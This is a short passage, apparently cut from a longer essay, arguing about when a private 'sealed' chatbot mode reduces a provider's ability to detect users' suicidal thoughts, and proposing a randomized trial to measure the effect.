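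The effect on detection is different for people in distress. Many of the therapy clients in Blanchard and Farber's survey had hidden their suicidal thoughts because they feared the consequences of disclosing them. If people like them would talk to a chatbot only in a sealed mode, their use of it doesn't reduce detection, since without it they would have had no conversation for the provider to monitor. Detection falls when people who would have spoken openly in ordinary chats switch to the sealed mode. A provider could estimate how many people do this by offering the mode to a random half of its users and comparing how often the two halves raise suicide in ordinary chats.
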